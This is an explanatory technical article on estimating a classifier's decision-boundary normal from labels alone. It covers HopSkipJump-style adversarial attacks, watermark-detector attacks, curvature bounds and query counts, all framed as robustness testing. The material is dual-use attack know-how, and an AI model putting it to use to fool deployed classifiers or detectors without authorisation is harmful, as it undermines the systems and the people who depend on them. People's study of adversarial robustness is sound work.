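# Monte Carlo gradient estimation at the decision boundary of black-box classifiers

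## Classifiers that return only a label, and what a boundary normal is

Monte Carlo gradient estimation at the decision boundary is a method for working out which way a classifier's boundary faces when the classifier returns nothing but labels. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "bus". Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches from one class to another. The method starts at a point on the boundary, adds small random perturbations to it, sends each perturbed input to the classifier, and averages over the answers to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. ("Monte Carlo" is the usual name for computations that average over random samples.)

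The method comes from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) found such inputs from labels alone by a random walk along the boundary, which took a great many trials. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) presented HopSkipJump, the first widely known label-only algorithm to use the direction perpendicular to the boundary in this search. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still describes Monte Carlo estimation as the canonical way to get that direction, but notes that it takes many queries and that a parallel line of methods does without it.

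### Three levels of access

Most classifiers compute a score for every class, usually a probability, and then report the class with the highest score. With full or "white-box" access, a tester has the structure and weights of the model and can compute any derivative. With score access, the tester sends in an input and gets back the score of each class. With label access, also called the "decision-based" or "hard-label" setting, the tester gets back only the winning class. *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent method for this setting, assumes no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, raw or normalised scores, or training data. Each input sent to the classifier and answered with a label is one query, and testers measure the efficiency of a label-only method by the number of queries it uses.

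Scores carry more information than labels, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) accordingly treats score-based methods as generally stronger. Brendel and colleagues argued for using labels partly because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. They also argued that labels are more reliable. A little randomness inside the model, or training that leaves the scores flat around each input, can spoil calculations that depend on small differences between scores. Labels are harder to spoil in this way because a classifier must return them to be useful.

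### The decision function, the boundary and the normal

Suppose a test starts from an input x\* with label c\*. For this test Chen and colleagues define a decision function S:

S(x) = (highest score among all classes other than c\*) − (score of c\*)

S is negative while the classifier returns the original label and positive once another class scores higher. To target a particular new label, a tester can instead define S as that label's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Both definitions reduce a problem with many classes to a binary one.

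The label function φ is the sign of S, either +1 or −1. A tester with label access can always work out φ, by checking whether the label has changed, but cannot see S. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where S = 0. The normal at a boundary point is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary there, and where S is differentiable with a non-zero gradient it is the gradient scaled to length one:

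n = ∇S / ‖∇S‖

It points towards the side on which S is positive.

For example, a machine might sort apples into "unripe" and "ripe" from two sensor readings, colour x₁ and softness x₂. Its hidden decision function is S = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, which is positive for ripe apples. The boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The gradient of S is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5, so the unit normal is (0.6, 0.8). An apple with readings (0, 0) has S = −5 and φ = −1. Someone who can only feed apples to the machine sees the label −1 but not the value of S.

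The same idea applies to a neural network with thousands of inputs, although the boundary is no longer a line. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that for two classes and smooth activation functions (the simple non-linear functions inside the network), the boundary is, with probability one, a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Such a surface has a single perpendicular line at each point. Many networks instead use ReLU units, which output either zero or their own input. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these pieces meet at an angle exactly where one unit switches on or off. The normal is constant on each piece and changes abruptly where pieces meet.

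### Why a tester wants the normal

The shortest way across a flat boundary is along its normal. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbation that changes the label in this case as −S(x)∇S/‖∇S‖². For the apple this is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Changing only the colour would take a change of 1.67, and changing only the softness would take 1.25. For a curved boundary, DeepFool repeats the calculation, each time treating S as linear around the current point.

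The normal still matters if a tester measures a change by the largest alteration to any single input value. The smallest change that reaches a flat boundary then shifts every value by the same amount, each in the direction given by the sign of the matching component of the normal. For the apple, that means raising both readings by 5/7.

The normal also helps determine when a search can stop. If a boundary point is the closest one to x\*, even just among its neighbours, the line from x\* to that point lies along the normal. If the two directions differ, a nearby boundary point is closer to x\*, and the difference between the directions shows which way to move.

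The length of the smallest label-changing perturbation is a common measure of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the average or median distance, over many inputs, to the nearest misclassified input. Carlini and colleagues prefer such worst-case measures to random testing because random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search for the nearest failure can find it. They acknowledge that small changes under a fixed distance measure are a narrow model of what happens to real inputs, though a system that fails this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too.

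Any label-changing input that a tester finds gives only an upper limit on the true smallest distance to the decision boundary, so a poor search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found label-changing perturbations with an average length of 0.19% of the image's length, while the fast gradient sign method, a one-step technique, gave 4.7%. Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because the one-step technique changes every pixel by the same amount and the experimenters fixed that amount for the whole dataset. Even so, a tester relying on the one-step figure would have overstated the model's robustness by a factor of about 25.

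### Why labels cannot be differentiated

With full access to the classifier, a tester can get the normal by differentiating S. If the classifier returns only labels, the tester can evaluate only φ, which is constant on each side of the boundary. The derivative of φ is therefore zero off the boundary and does not exist on it.

Numerical differentiation also fails. It moves the input a small distance h and divides the change in output by h. Raising the colour reading of the apple at (0, 0) by 0.01 changes S from −5 to −4.97, which gives the correct slope of 3. The label stays "unripe", so the same calculation on φ gives zero, as it does in every direction until the step is long enough to reach the boundary. From a point on the boundary, a step to the far side changes φ by 2 and gives a quotient of 2/h, which depends only on the step size the tester chose. The size of the quotient is therefore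 uninformative, but the side on which the step lands does hold information about the normal. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) describe the same obstacle in optimisation. Replacing scores with labels in the usual objective turns a continuous function into a step function, which gradient methods cannot minimise.

A tester who can see scores avoids these problems. The difference S(x + hu) − S(x), divided by h, approximates the slope of S in the direction u. Multiplying each slope by its u and averaging over many random directions recovers the direction of the gradient. Minimising a function from its values alone is called zeroth-order optimisation, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes score-based testing as zeroth-order minimisation of the margin between the original class and the highest-scoring other class. Chen and colleagues designed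 their label-only estimate with these methods in mind but consider the label-only problem harder, because each query returns a binary answer instead of a number.

Cheng and colleagues kept zeroth-order methods by applying them to a different function, the distance from x\* to the boundary along a direction θ. This distance usually varies continuously with θ, and a tester can measure it with labels by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the boundary. However, each measurement requires a full search, and they found slopes from single random directions so noisy that they averaged 20 at a time. The Monte Carlo estimate instead averages random perturbations around one boundary point, weighted by their labels.

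### Measuring the error, and how small a random component is

Labels cannot determine the length of the gradient. The functions S and 10S have the same sign everywhere, so they produce identical labels for every input, yet one gradient is ten times as long as the other. Only the direction is recoverable, and a measure of error should depend only on direction. The standard choice is the cosine similarity between an estimate v and the true normal n:

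cos(v, n) = (v · n) / (‖v‖ ‖n‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate matches the true direction, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to it and so useless. In experiments, Chen and colleagues measure the cosine between their estimate and the model's true gradient, which they can compute because they have full access to the model. If the boundary is flat and lies at perpendicular distance r, a straight move along a direction with cosine c reaches it after a distance r/c. In the apple example, the "colour only" direction has a cosine of 0.6, which gives the length of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

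How good is a random guess? Take a random unit vector u with d components. The squares of the components add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average square is 1/d. The same holds for the component along any fixed direction, including the normal, because a random direction has no preferred axis. The typical size of that component is therefore 1/√d. (Chen and colleagues use the full distribution: the square follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d−1)/2, whose mean is 1/d.)

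A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528 and 1/√d is about 0.0026. About 95% of random directions have a cosine with the normal between −0.005 and 0.005, and the largest cosine among a thousand random directions is usually below 0.01. Nearly every random perturbation of an image is therefore almost parallel to the boundary.

Image classifiers can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under tiny chosen changes because a random direction has a cosine of only about 1/√d with the boundary normal. Reaching a flat boundary along a random direction therefore takes a move about √d times longer than the shortest one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and put the factor at roughly 400 for ImageNet. *Robustness of classifiers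 to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the relation to other kinds of random noise.

Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether real boundaries are flat enough. They restricted the search to combinations of m randomly chosen directions. If the boundary is flat, the smallest change should then be √(d/m) times the unrestricted one. Across four networks, with m as low as a hundredth of d, the measured ratio was on average within 10% of this prediction, which is good but indirect evidence of flatness. Because curvature is difficult to calculate in high dimensions, they judged it by eye from two-dimensional slices. The slices showed sharp bends where the boundaries of different classes meet. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices through a network's boundary near a single input that range from nearly flat to strongly curved, depending on their directions. "Nearly flat"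 is best read as describing small neighbourhoods, and a tester can check it with labels. If the boundary is close to flat at the scale of the steps, Brendel and colleagues expect about half of small random sideways steps from a boundary point to keep their label. They shorten the steps when the share falls well below half.

### Three meanings of "non-differentiable"

Papers on label-only testing often describe a classifier as "non-differentiable" or as having no gradient, which may mean any of three different things.

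Often the gradient exists but the tester has no access to it. The standard case is an ordinary neural network behind an interface that returns only labels. S has a gradient almost everywhere and the boundary has a normal, so an estimate from labels has a definite target.

Some defences make the gradient useless even to someone with full access, an effect called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe defences that shatter gradients with non-differentiable operations or numerical instability, randomise them, or make them vanish or explode by running many computations in sequence. They found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on such effects, and they broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Masking can leave the boundary unchanged. For example, multiplying all the raw scores by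 a large constant saturates the probabilities and can shrink their computed gradients to zero, yet every label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend at least one label-only test. An attacker with full access can do anything a label-only attacker can, so if a method without gradients beats one with them, the gradients are probably masked. Randomised defences are a harder case because they can make φ itself random.

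Finally, some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, so its scores, like its labels, stay constant within each region of inputs and can jump between regions. φ and the boundary still exist for such a model, but the normal can no longer be the direction of a gradient. Chen and colleagues, who ran their algorithm on a model of this type, remark that "gradient direction" would need another definition there.

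## How labels around a boundary point yield a direction

Suppose a tester has found a point x on the decision boundary and wants to estimate the normal there. The tester adds a short random perturbation to x and queries the label. If the label is +1, the perturbation points at least slightly towards the positive side. If the label is −1, the reversed perturbation does. The vector from one query is a poor estimate of the normal, because in many dimensions it is almost parallel to the boundary. Averaging the vectors from many queries gives a much better estimate, because their components along the boundary point in all directions and mostly cancel.

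### The estimator

Chen and colleagues write this average as a formula. The tester draws B random vectors u of length one, with every direction equally likely, and queries the classifier at x + δu for each of them. The sampling radius δ is a small number that sets the length of the perturbations. The estimate is

v = average over the B draws of φ(x + δu) · u

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector, the estimated normal. The B queries don't depend on each other's answers, so the tester can send them in one batch. Chen and colleagues say this saves time compared with the random walk of Brendel and colleagues.

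The apple sorter shows the arithmetic. Its hidden decision function is S = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, its normal is (0.6, 0.8), and the point (1, 0.5) lies on its boundary. With δ = 0.1, four perturbations give these results:

| Perturbation u | Input sent | Hidden S | Label φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | (1.06, 0.42) | −0.14 | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0.6) | 0.40 | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 0.5) | 0.30 | +1 | (1, 0) |
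| (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.92, 0.44) | −0.48 | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The average of the last column is (0.3, 0.6). Scaled to length one, it becomes (0.45, 0.89), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the true normal. The estimate is about 10 degrees off after four queries.

The error arises because a label doesn't show how much a perturbation changes S. The perturbation (0.6, −0.8) runs nearly along the boundary and changes S by only 0.14, while (−0.8, −0.6) runs almost straight away from the ripe side and changes S by 0.48. Both have the same weight in the average. If the tester could see S and weighted each perturbation by its value of S, the same four vectors would sum to exactly (0.6, 0.8). The match is exact because these four perturbations form two perpendicular pairs. With labels alone, the tester needs more samples to make up for the missing sizes.

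### Why the average points along the normal

On a flat boundary, symmetry is enough to prove that the method works. Split each perturbation into a part along the normal and a sideways part w that is parallel to the boundary:

u = (n · u) n + w

If the boundary is flat and passes through x, the label of x + δu is the sign of n · u. Multiplying u by that sign gives

φ(x + δu) · u = |n · u| n + (sign of n · u) w

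Every u has a mirror image with the same part along the normal and the opposite sideways part, −w. The two vectors are equally likely and have the same label, so their sideways parts cancel. Only the part along the normal survives. If E[...] stands for the expected value, meaning the average over all possible draws, then

E[φ(x + δu) · u] = E|n · u| · n

The expected estimate therefore points exactly along the normal. Its length is E|n · u|, the average size of the component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction. In two dimensions this is 2/π, or about 0.64. In many dimensions n · u behaves like a Gaussian variable with spread 1/√d, and the average size of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its spread. So

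E|n · u| ≈ √(2/(πd))

In the apple example, the average of the four vectors has a component of 0.66 along the normal and 0.12 sideways. As the number of samples grows, these approach 0.64 and 0. For an image with d = 150,528, each labelled perturbation contributes on average only about 0.002 along the normal, along with a sideways part of length almost 1, which is why the method needs many queries.

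When the boundary is flat and passes through x, the sampling radius does not affect the estimate, because changing a perturbation's length does not change its label. The radius matters when the boundary curves or when x lies slightly to one side of it.

The cancellation in the proof requires the tester to draw perturbations from a distribution that is symmetric about the normal. Since the tester does not know the normal, the safe choice is a distribution that is the same in every direction. If some directions are more likely than others, the average is also biased towards them.

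The size of the gradient has also dropped out, since labels do not depend on it. The direction is enough for a robustness test, but some other uses need the size too. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* explains that, in a ReLU network, the gradients of S on the two sides of a bend in the boundary differ by a multiple of the weight vector of the unit that switches there. Subtracting one full gradient from the other would therefore give those weights up to scale. Labels give each normal only up to its own unknown factor, so subtracting the normals does not directly give the weights.

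### The gradient of a smoothed label function

A different derivation reaches the same estimator without assuming a flat boundary, or even a decision function that has a gradient. Averaging the label function φ over a small cloud of inputs smooths out its jump at the boundary. Let z be a vector of d independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and spread 1, and define the smoothed label function

F(x) = E[φ(x + βz)]

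F(x) is the mean label of a Gaussian cloud centred at x with standard deviation β in every direction. F is near +1 deep inside the positive side, near −1 deep inside the negative side, and 0 on a flat boundary. In the apple example with β = 0.1, moving the cloud from the boundary to 0.05 inside the ripe side raises the share of "ripe" labels from 50% to 69% and F from 0 to 0.38, whereas φ jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary.

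F has a gradient everywhere, and the tester can estimate it from labels because

E[φ(x + βz) · z] = β ∇F(x)

To see why, let y = x + βz be the input the tester sends. F(x) is then the integral over all inputs y of φ(y) times the density of the cloud at y. Moving x moves the cloud but does not change φ(y), so the derivative acts only on the density. The density is proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2β²)), so its gradient with respect to x is the density times (y − x)/β² = z/β. Therefore ∇F(x) is the expected value of φ(y) · z/β, and multiplying by β gives the identity.

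The derivation never differentiates φ. It requires only that φ is bounded and can be averaged, which holds for any classifier a tester could run. A tester who can see scores could replace φ with S to get the corresponding estimate. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on such estimates, which use a single function value for each random direction.

On a flat boundary, E[φ(x + βz) · z] is about 0.80 n. The 0.80 is the average of the label times the perturbation's component along the normal, in units of β. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) call it α in *PopSkipJump*, a version of HopSkipJump for classifiers with random labels. This factor measures how much each label contributes to the direction, and it falls when the centre moves off the boundary or the labels become noisy.

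Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced the fixed-length perturbations with Gaussian ones to simplify the algebra, and they note that the change makes no practical difference in high dimensions. The direction of a Gaussian vector is uniformly distributed, and in high dimensions its length is nearly constant. For d = 150,528, the length typically varies by about 0.2%. Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation β = δ/√d in each coordinate are therefore distributed almost uniformly on a sphere of radius δ.

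The gradient of the smoothed label function F can also define a "gradient direction" for a model that has no gradient. The average of labelled perturbations estimates this gradient whether or not the model is smooth. At corners, such as those of a decision tree's boundary, it combines the directions of the faces that meet there. Chen and colleagues suggest subgradients, which generalise the derivative to functions with kinks, as another possible substitute.

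F has a gradient at every point, but the gradient cannot be measured at every point. The apple at (0, 0) is at distance 1 from the boundary, which is ten times the spread when β = 0.1, so the chance that a perturbed copy is labeled "ripe" is below 10⁻²². A tester would see only "unripe" labels, and averaging perturbations that all have the same label gives no information about the boundary.

### How far curvature can tilt the estimate

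Where the boundary is not flat, the labels of some perturbations differ from those that a flat boundary would give. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues limits the damage. They assume that S(x) = 0 and that near x the gradient of S changes at a limited rate. For some constant L, any two nearby points y and y′ satisfy

‖∇S(y) − ∇S(y′)‖ ≤ L ‖y − y′‖

A function with this property has "L-Lipschitz gradients". L is 0 for the apple sorter, because its gradient is the same everywhere, and it is large for a function whose gradient swings round over a short distance. The theorem then states that

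cos(E[v], ∇S(x)) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²)

The ratio R = ‖∇S(x)‖/L is a length, and the boundary at x bends no more sharply than a sphere of radius R. In terms of R, the bound is 1 − (9/8)(δd/R)². It approaches 1 as δ shrinks to zero, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by calling the estimate asymptotically unbiased.

By Taylor's theorem, S(x + δu) equals δ∇S(x) · u plus a remainder of at most Lδ²/2 in size. When |n · u| exceeds δ/(2R), the remainder is too small to change the sign of S. The proof therefore divides the sphere of directions into an upper cap, where every label is +1, a lower cap, where every label is −1, and a band around the equator, where the label may be either, depending on the curvature.

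In the two caps, the labelled perturbations are exactly what they would be on a flat boundary. Only the band can pull the average away from the normal. If p is the probability that a random direction falls in the band, Chen and colleagues show that the expected vector moves by at most 3p. What counts is the size of this error relative to the signal, E|n · u|. From the exact distribution of (n · u)² they obtain

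p / E|n · u| ≤ δ(d − 1)/(2R)

The relative error is then at most 3δ(d − 1)/(2R). The bound subtracts half the square of this number, (9/8)(δ(d − 1)/R)², from 1. The theorem as stated has d in place of d − 1, which makes it slightly weaker.

For images with d = 150,528, this bound is above zero only if δ is less than about six millionths of R. At δ = R/d, just outside that limit, the band contains only one perturbation in a thousand. But the signal is only 0.002 long, and the proof allows the band to contribute an error of 0.003. An error that large would require all the mislabelled vectors to point in the same sideways direction. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the actual sum of the mislabelled vectors is far shorter.

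The bound can also be loose because L depends on S and not just on the boundary. Suppose the apple sorter used S + S² instead of S. Every label near the boundary would stay the same, and the boundary would still be a straight line, but the gradient would now vary, and L would be 50. R would be 0.1, and for δ = 0.1 the theorem would guarantee only a cosine of at least −3.5, although the true cosine is 1.

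### Which shapes tilt the estimate

The mirror argument from the flat case shows which kinds of curvature harm the estimate. Let w be the part of u along the tangent plane at x, and let h(δw) be the boundary's height above that plane at sideways displacement δw. The perturbation δu gets the label +1 if its part along the normal exceeds this height, that is, if δ(n · u) > h(δw).

Suppose the boundary has the same height on opposite sides, so that h(w) = h(−w). A perturbation and its mirror image then get the same label. Their sideways parts cancel, as they did on the flat boundary, and the expected estimate points exactly along the normal. Bowls, domes, troughs and saddles all have this symmetry, as does the leading term in the shape of any smooth boundary, because that term is quadratic in w. The expected estimate can tilt away from the normal only if the boundary differs between opposite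 sides, for example when it curves upwards on the left and is straight on the right.

Symmetric curvature still unbalances the labels. If the boundary is a bowl with the positive side inside, more than half of the perturbations land on the negative side. For a spherical boundary of radius R with the positive side outside, the label is +1 whenever n · u > −δ/(2R). With d = 150,528 and δ = R/100, about 97% of the labels are +1. The expected estimate still points exactly along the normal, but it is only 15% as long as on a flat boundary, so the same number of queries gives a much noisier direction.

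There is an exact description of what the estimator aims at, and it follows from a fact about closed surfaces. The outward normals of any closed surface, weighted by area, add up to zero, which is why even pressure on a sealed container does not push it in any direction. Draw a ball of radius δ around x, and take the part of the ball on the positive side of the boundary. Its surface consists of a piece of the sphere, made up of all the directions u with label +1, and the piece of the decision boundary inside the ball. For the outward normals to add up to zero, the sum of these u must equal the sum of the boundary's normals n over that piece. The part on the negative side gives the same sum with the opposite sign, and the label −1 reverses it. So, apart from a constant factor,

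E[φ(x + δu) · u] = sum of the normals, weighted by area, over the boundary inside the ball

The estimator therefore approximates the boundary's average normal direction within the ball, which may differ from its normal direction at x.

In two dimensions, the normals along the boundary inside the circle add up to a vector perpendicular to the straight line between the two points where the boundary leaves the circle. The expected direction is therefore perpendicular to this line too. For example, when x = (0, 0), the true normal is (0, 1) and δ = 0.1, a boundary that curves upwards on both sides may leave the circle at (−0.096, 0.028) and (0.096, 0.028). The line between these points is level, so the expected direction is exactly (0, 1), even though only 41% of the labels are +1. If the right half is unchanged but the left half is straight and leaves the circle at (−0.1, 0), the line rises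 by 0.028 over a width of 0.196. The expected direction then tilts by about 8 degrees, and its cosine with the true normal is 0.99.

The same fact leads to a much better guarantee than Theorem 2, under the same assumption. Within the ball, the gradient of S differs from ∇S(x) by at most Lδ. If δ is less than R, every boundary normal in the ball is then within an angle of arcsin(δ/R) of the normal at x. An average of vectors that all lie inside such a cone lies inside it too, so

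cos(E[v], ∇S(x)) ≥ √(1 − (δ/R)²)

This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, and it equals 0.99995 for δ = R/100. For the same radius in 150,528 dimensions, Theorem 2 gives a bound of about −2.5 million, which is true but uninformative. Curvature on the scale of the sampling radius mostly weakens the signal and barely changes its direction.

A result in *QEBA* (2020), a later label-only method that draws its perturbations from a smaller set of directions, supports this reading. It concerns the average cosine of an estimate from a limited batch, whereas Theorem 2 concerns the direction of the average over endless samples. The B perturbations in the batch are perpendicular to one another. Adding such vectors, whatever their signs, always gives a vector of length √B, so the cosine depends only on the parts along the normal. In m dimensions, the result is

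(2q − 1) · c √(B/m) ≤ expected cosine ≤ c √(B/m), where q = (1 − (δ/(2R))²)^((m−1)/2)

Here c is a constant between 2/π and 1 that depends only on m, and the factor √(B/m) reflects the number of samples. The share of the signal that comes from the two caps is q. The lower bound assumes that every label in the band is wrong, so it subtracts the remaining share, 1 − q, from q. For m = 150,528 and δ = R/1000, q is 0.98, and the expected cosine is at least 96% of its value on a flat boundary. At the same radius, Theorem 2 gives a lower bound of about −25,000 on the cosine.

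All three bounds assume that the gradient of S changes gradually. This is false at the bends in a ReLU network's boundary, where the gradient jumps, and for any classifier with three or more classes at points where two of the competing classes tie, because S contains the highest score among them. The sum of normals does not need this assumption. At a bend between two flat pieces, the expected estimate is a mixture of their two normals, weighted by how much of each piece lies in the ball. If x is further than δ from every bend, the boundary inside the ball is flat and the estimate has no bias.

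### Where the method came from

People probed yes-or-no classifiers near their boundaries long before researchers on adversarial examples did. A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in an image or a recording, usually to identify illegal copies. A watermark detector reports whether the pattern is present, so it is a classifier with two labels. Anyone who wants to remove the watermark with as little damage as possible must find the nearest input on the other side of the detector's boundary.

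Maho, Furon and Le Merrer trace the modern techniques back to the watermarking literature in *SurFree*, which presents a label-only method that does not estimate the normal. They write that this literature, starting with a 1997 paper by Cox and Linnartz, already contained the binary search for a boundary point, the estimation of a gradient at that point, and the restriction of the search to fewer dimensions. Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk asked in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998) whether someone with a black-box detector could work out the secret behind a watermark, and how much work that would take. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) later proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges, using the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent random trials settles at its expected value. This suggests that the algorithm already averaged over random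 trials, as the Monte Carlo estimate does.

The best-known method from this period is the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006), which needs only the detector's yes-or-no output and no knowledge of the detection function. Maho and colleagues call HopSkipJump "very similar" to it. Both methods find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, estimate a gradient there, take a step, and shorten the step if it does not help.

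The Blind Newton attack and HopSkipJump estimate the gradient quite differently. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) describes the older method, the Blind Newton attack, in detail. The attack starts with a direction t and uses an interval search to measure the distance to the boundary along it. It then changes one component of t by 0.001, measures the distance again with another search, and divides the change in squared distance by 0.001. Doing this for every component gives the gradient of the squared distance. The 512 by 512 test images have 262,144 components, each with its own search, so one full pass takes millions of queries. *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice*, by Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues, gives the same procedure in pseudo-code, which a separate group in Siena used to rebuild the method. The Blind Newton attack's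 gradient estimate is closer to that of Cheng and colleagues, who also differentiate the distance to the boundary, than to HopSkipJump's.

Comesaña and Pérez-González found that they could save queries by computing a few components of the gradient estimate and setting the rest to zero. Their method needs only a direction in which the distance falls, and any estimate with a positive inner product with the true gradient provides one.

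Watermark researchers also asked whether it is better to change one component at a time or all of them together. El Choubassi and Moulin compared the two in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, using a model where each test signal gives a noisy measurement of the detector's internal score. For the same number of measurements, signals with a single non-zero component gave an error no larger than signals in which every component varied at random, because in the random signals the other components interfere with the one being estimated. This does not settle which is better for estimates from single labels, because each score measurement in their model takes a whole binary search, while the Monte Carlo estimate uses one query per perturbation.

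Watermarking and machine learning researchers took little notice of each other. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) found in *Fraternal Twins* that the two groups had developed similar attacks and defences in parallel. Machine learning researchers had concentrated on full access to the model, while watermarking researchers had studied black-box detectors extensively. Chen and colleagues cite none of the watermarking papers.

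Chen and colleagues improved most directly on the Boundary Attack, the random walk of Brendel and colleagues. At each step, this method proposes a random perturbation that brings the current input closer to the original. If the perturbed input still has the wrong label, the walk moves there. Otherwise the method drops the perturbation and tries another. Chen and colleagues consider this wasteful, because each dropped perturbation used a query and its label also carries information about the boundary. Their average gives perturbations labeled −1 the same weight as those labeled +1, but reverses their direction.

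## How many queries an accurate direction takes

On a flat boundary, the expected estimate points exactly along the normal, but the average over a finite batch of labelled perturbations also has a random part perpendicular to it. For an image, this random part is far longer than the part along the normal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out how the cosine similarity between the estimate and the normal depends on B, the number of queries in the batch.

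### The sample-size law

Suppose the boundary is flat and passes through the centre x. The tester draws B Gaussian vectors z, queries the classifier at x + βz for each, and averages φ(x + βz) · z. We can rotate the axes so that one of them points along the boundary's normal.

The average's component along the normal is close to the signal factor α = √(2/π), about 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.60/√B across batches.

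The label depends only on the component along the normal, so it is independent of the components along the other d − 1 axes. Multiplying a standard Gaussian variable by an independent +1 or −1 doesn't change its distribution, so along each of these axes the average of B such products has mean 0 and variance 1/B. The squares of these averages add up to about (d − 1)/B over all d − 1 axes.

The estimate therefore has a part of length α along the normal and a sideways part of length about √((d − 1)/B). The cosine is the first length divided by the length of the whole vector, which gives

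expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(Bα²)), with α² = 2/π ≈ 0.64

(In the limit stated in their Lemma 6, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues print α where α² belongs. Their proof leads to α², as does their main formula.)

Physicists who studied neural networks knew this law much earlier. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, derive it for recovering an unknown flat boundary from B random labelled examples with the Hebb rule, which adds up the examples weighted by their labels. The sum's component along the boundary's normal grows in proportion to B, while its sideways component follows a random walk and grows only as √B. The two are equally long when B is about 1.57 times d, and the cosine between the sum and the normal is then 0.71.

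The last step of the derivation replaces two random quantities with their averages. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this step by simulation. They combined 13 values each of B and d, from 10 to 10,000, with 18 levels of label randomness, including none, and compared the formula with the mean cosine over repeated draws. Their draws assume a flat boundary, so the simulation does not test whether real boundaries are flat enough. The averaging causes little error at the batch sizes that matter here. With B = 100 and d = 784, the mean cosine is well within 1% of the formula by a second-order calculation, although the cosine for a single batch typically differs from the formula by about 8%.

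The table gives the expected cosine for a 28 by 28 greyscale image, a 32 by 32 colour image and a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Dimension d | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 150,528 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.20 |

By default, HopSkipJump uses 100√t queries for the estimate in round t, so it starts at 100 queries (the left-hand column) and reaches 1,000 (the middle column) in round 100. On large images, its estimates are nearly perpendicular to the true normal throughout the attack.

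### From a wanted cosine to a number of queries

Solving the law for B gives the number of queries for a wanted cosine C:

B ≈ (d − 1)/α² · C²/(1 − C²)

On a flat boundary, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 0.52 queries per dimension, 0.9 takes 6.7, and 0.99 takes 77. That is about 410, 5,200 and 61,000 queries for the 28 by 28 image, and about 79,000, one million and 11.6 million for the 224 by 224 image.

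When the number of queries B is much smaller than the dimension d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the normal grows as √B. When B is much larger than d, the angle itself shrinks as 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The angle depends on the dimension only through the ratio B/d.

The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal factor α, so halving α quadruples it. Random labels and a centre that lies off the boundary both lower α, and curvature can too. For the spherical boundary in the previous section, where the signal was 15% of its flat value, the plain average would need about 44 times as many queries as on a flat boundary to reach the same cosine.

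A tester without access to the model can't compute the true cosine between the estimate and the normal, but can estimate it from fresh labels. If the angle between them is θ, the flat boundaries perpendicular to each give a random perturbation different labels with probability θ/π, as Horner and Kühn explain. A tester can therefore use the estimate to predict the labels of new perturbations and count the mistakes. A cosine of 0.94 produces mistakes on about 11% of them. A cosine of 0.021 produces mistakes on 49.3%, and it takes about 23,000 queries to distinguish that from the 50% expected from guessing by two standard errors. For large images, the check takes far more queries than the 100 that produced the estimate.

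### Why a cosine of 0.02 is still useful

An estimate with a cosine of 0.021 is almost 89 degrees away from the normal, but a single labelled perturbation has an average cosine of only √(2/(πd)), or 0.0021 for the large image. When B is much smaller than d, the law reduces to √(2B/(πd)), so the cosine grows as √B, and a hundred queries give a cosine ten times as large as one query does.

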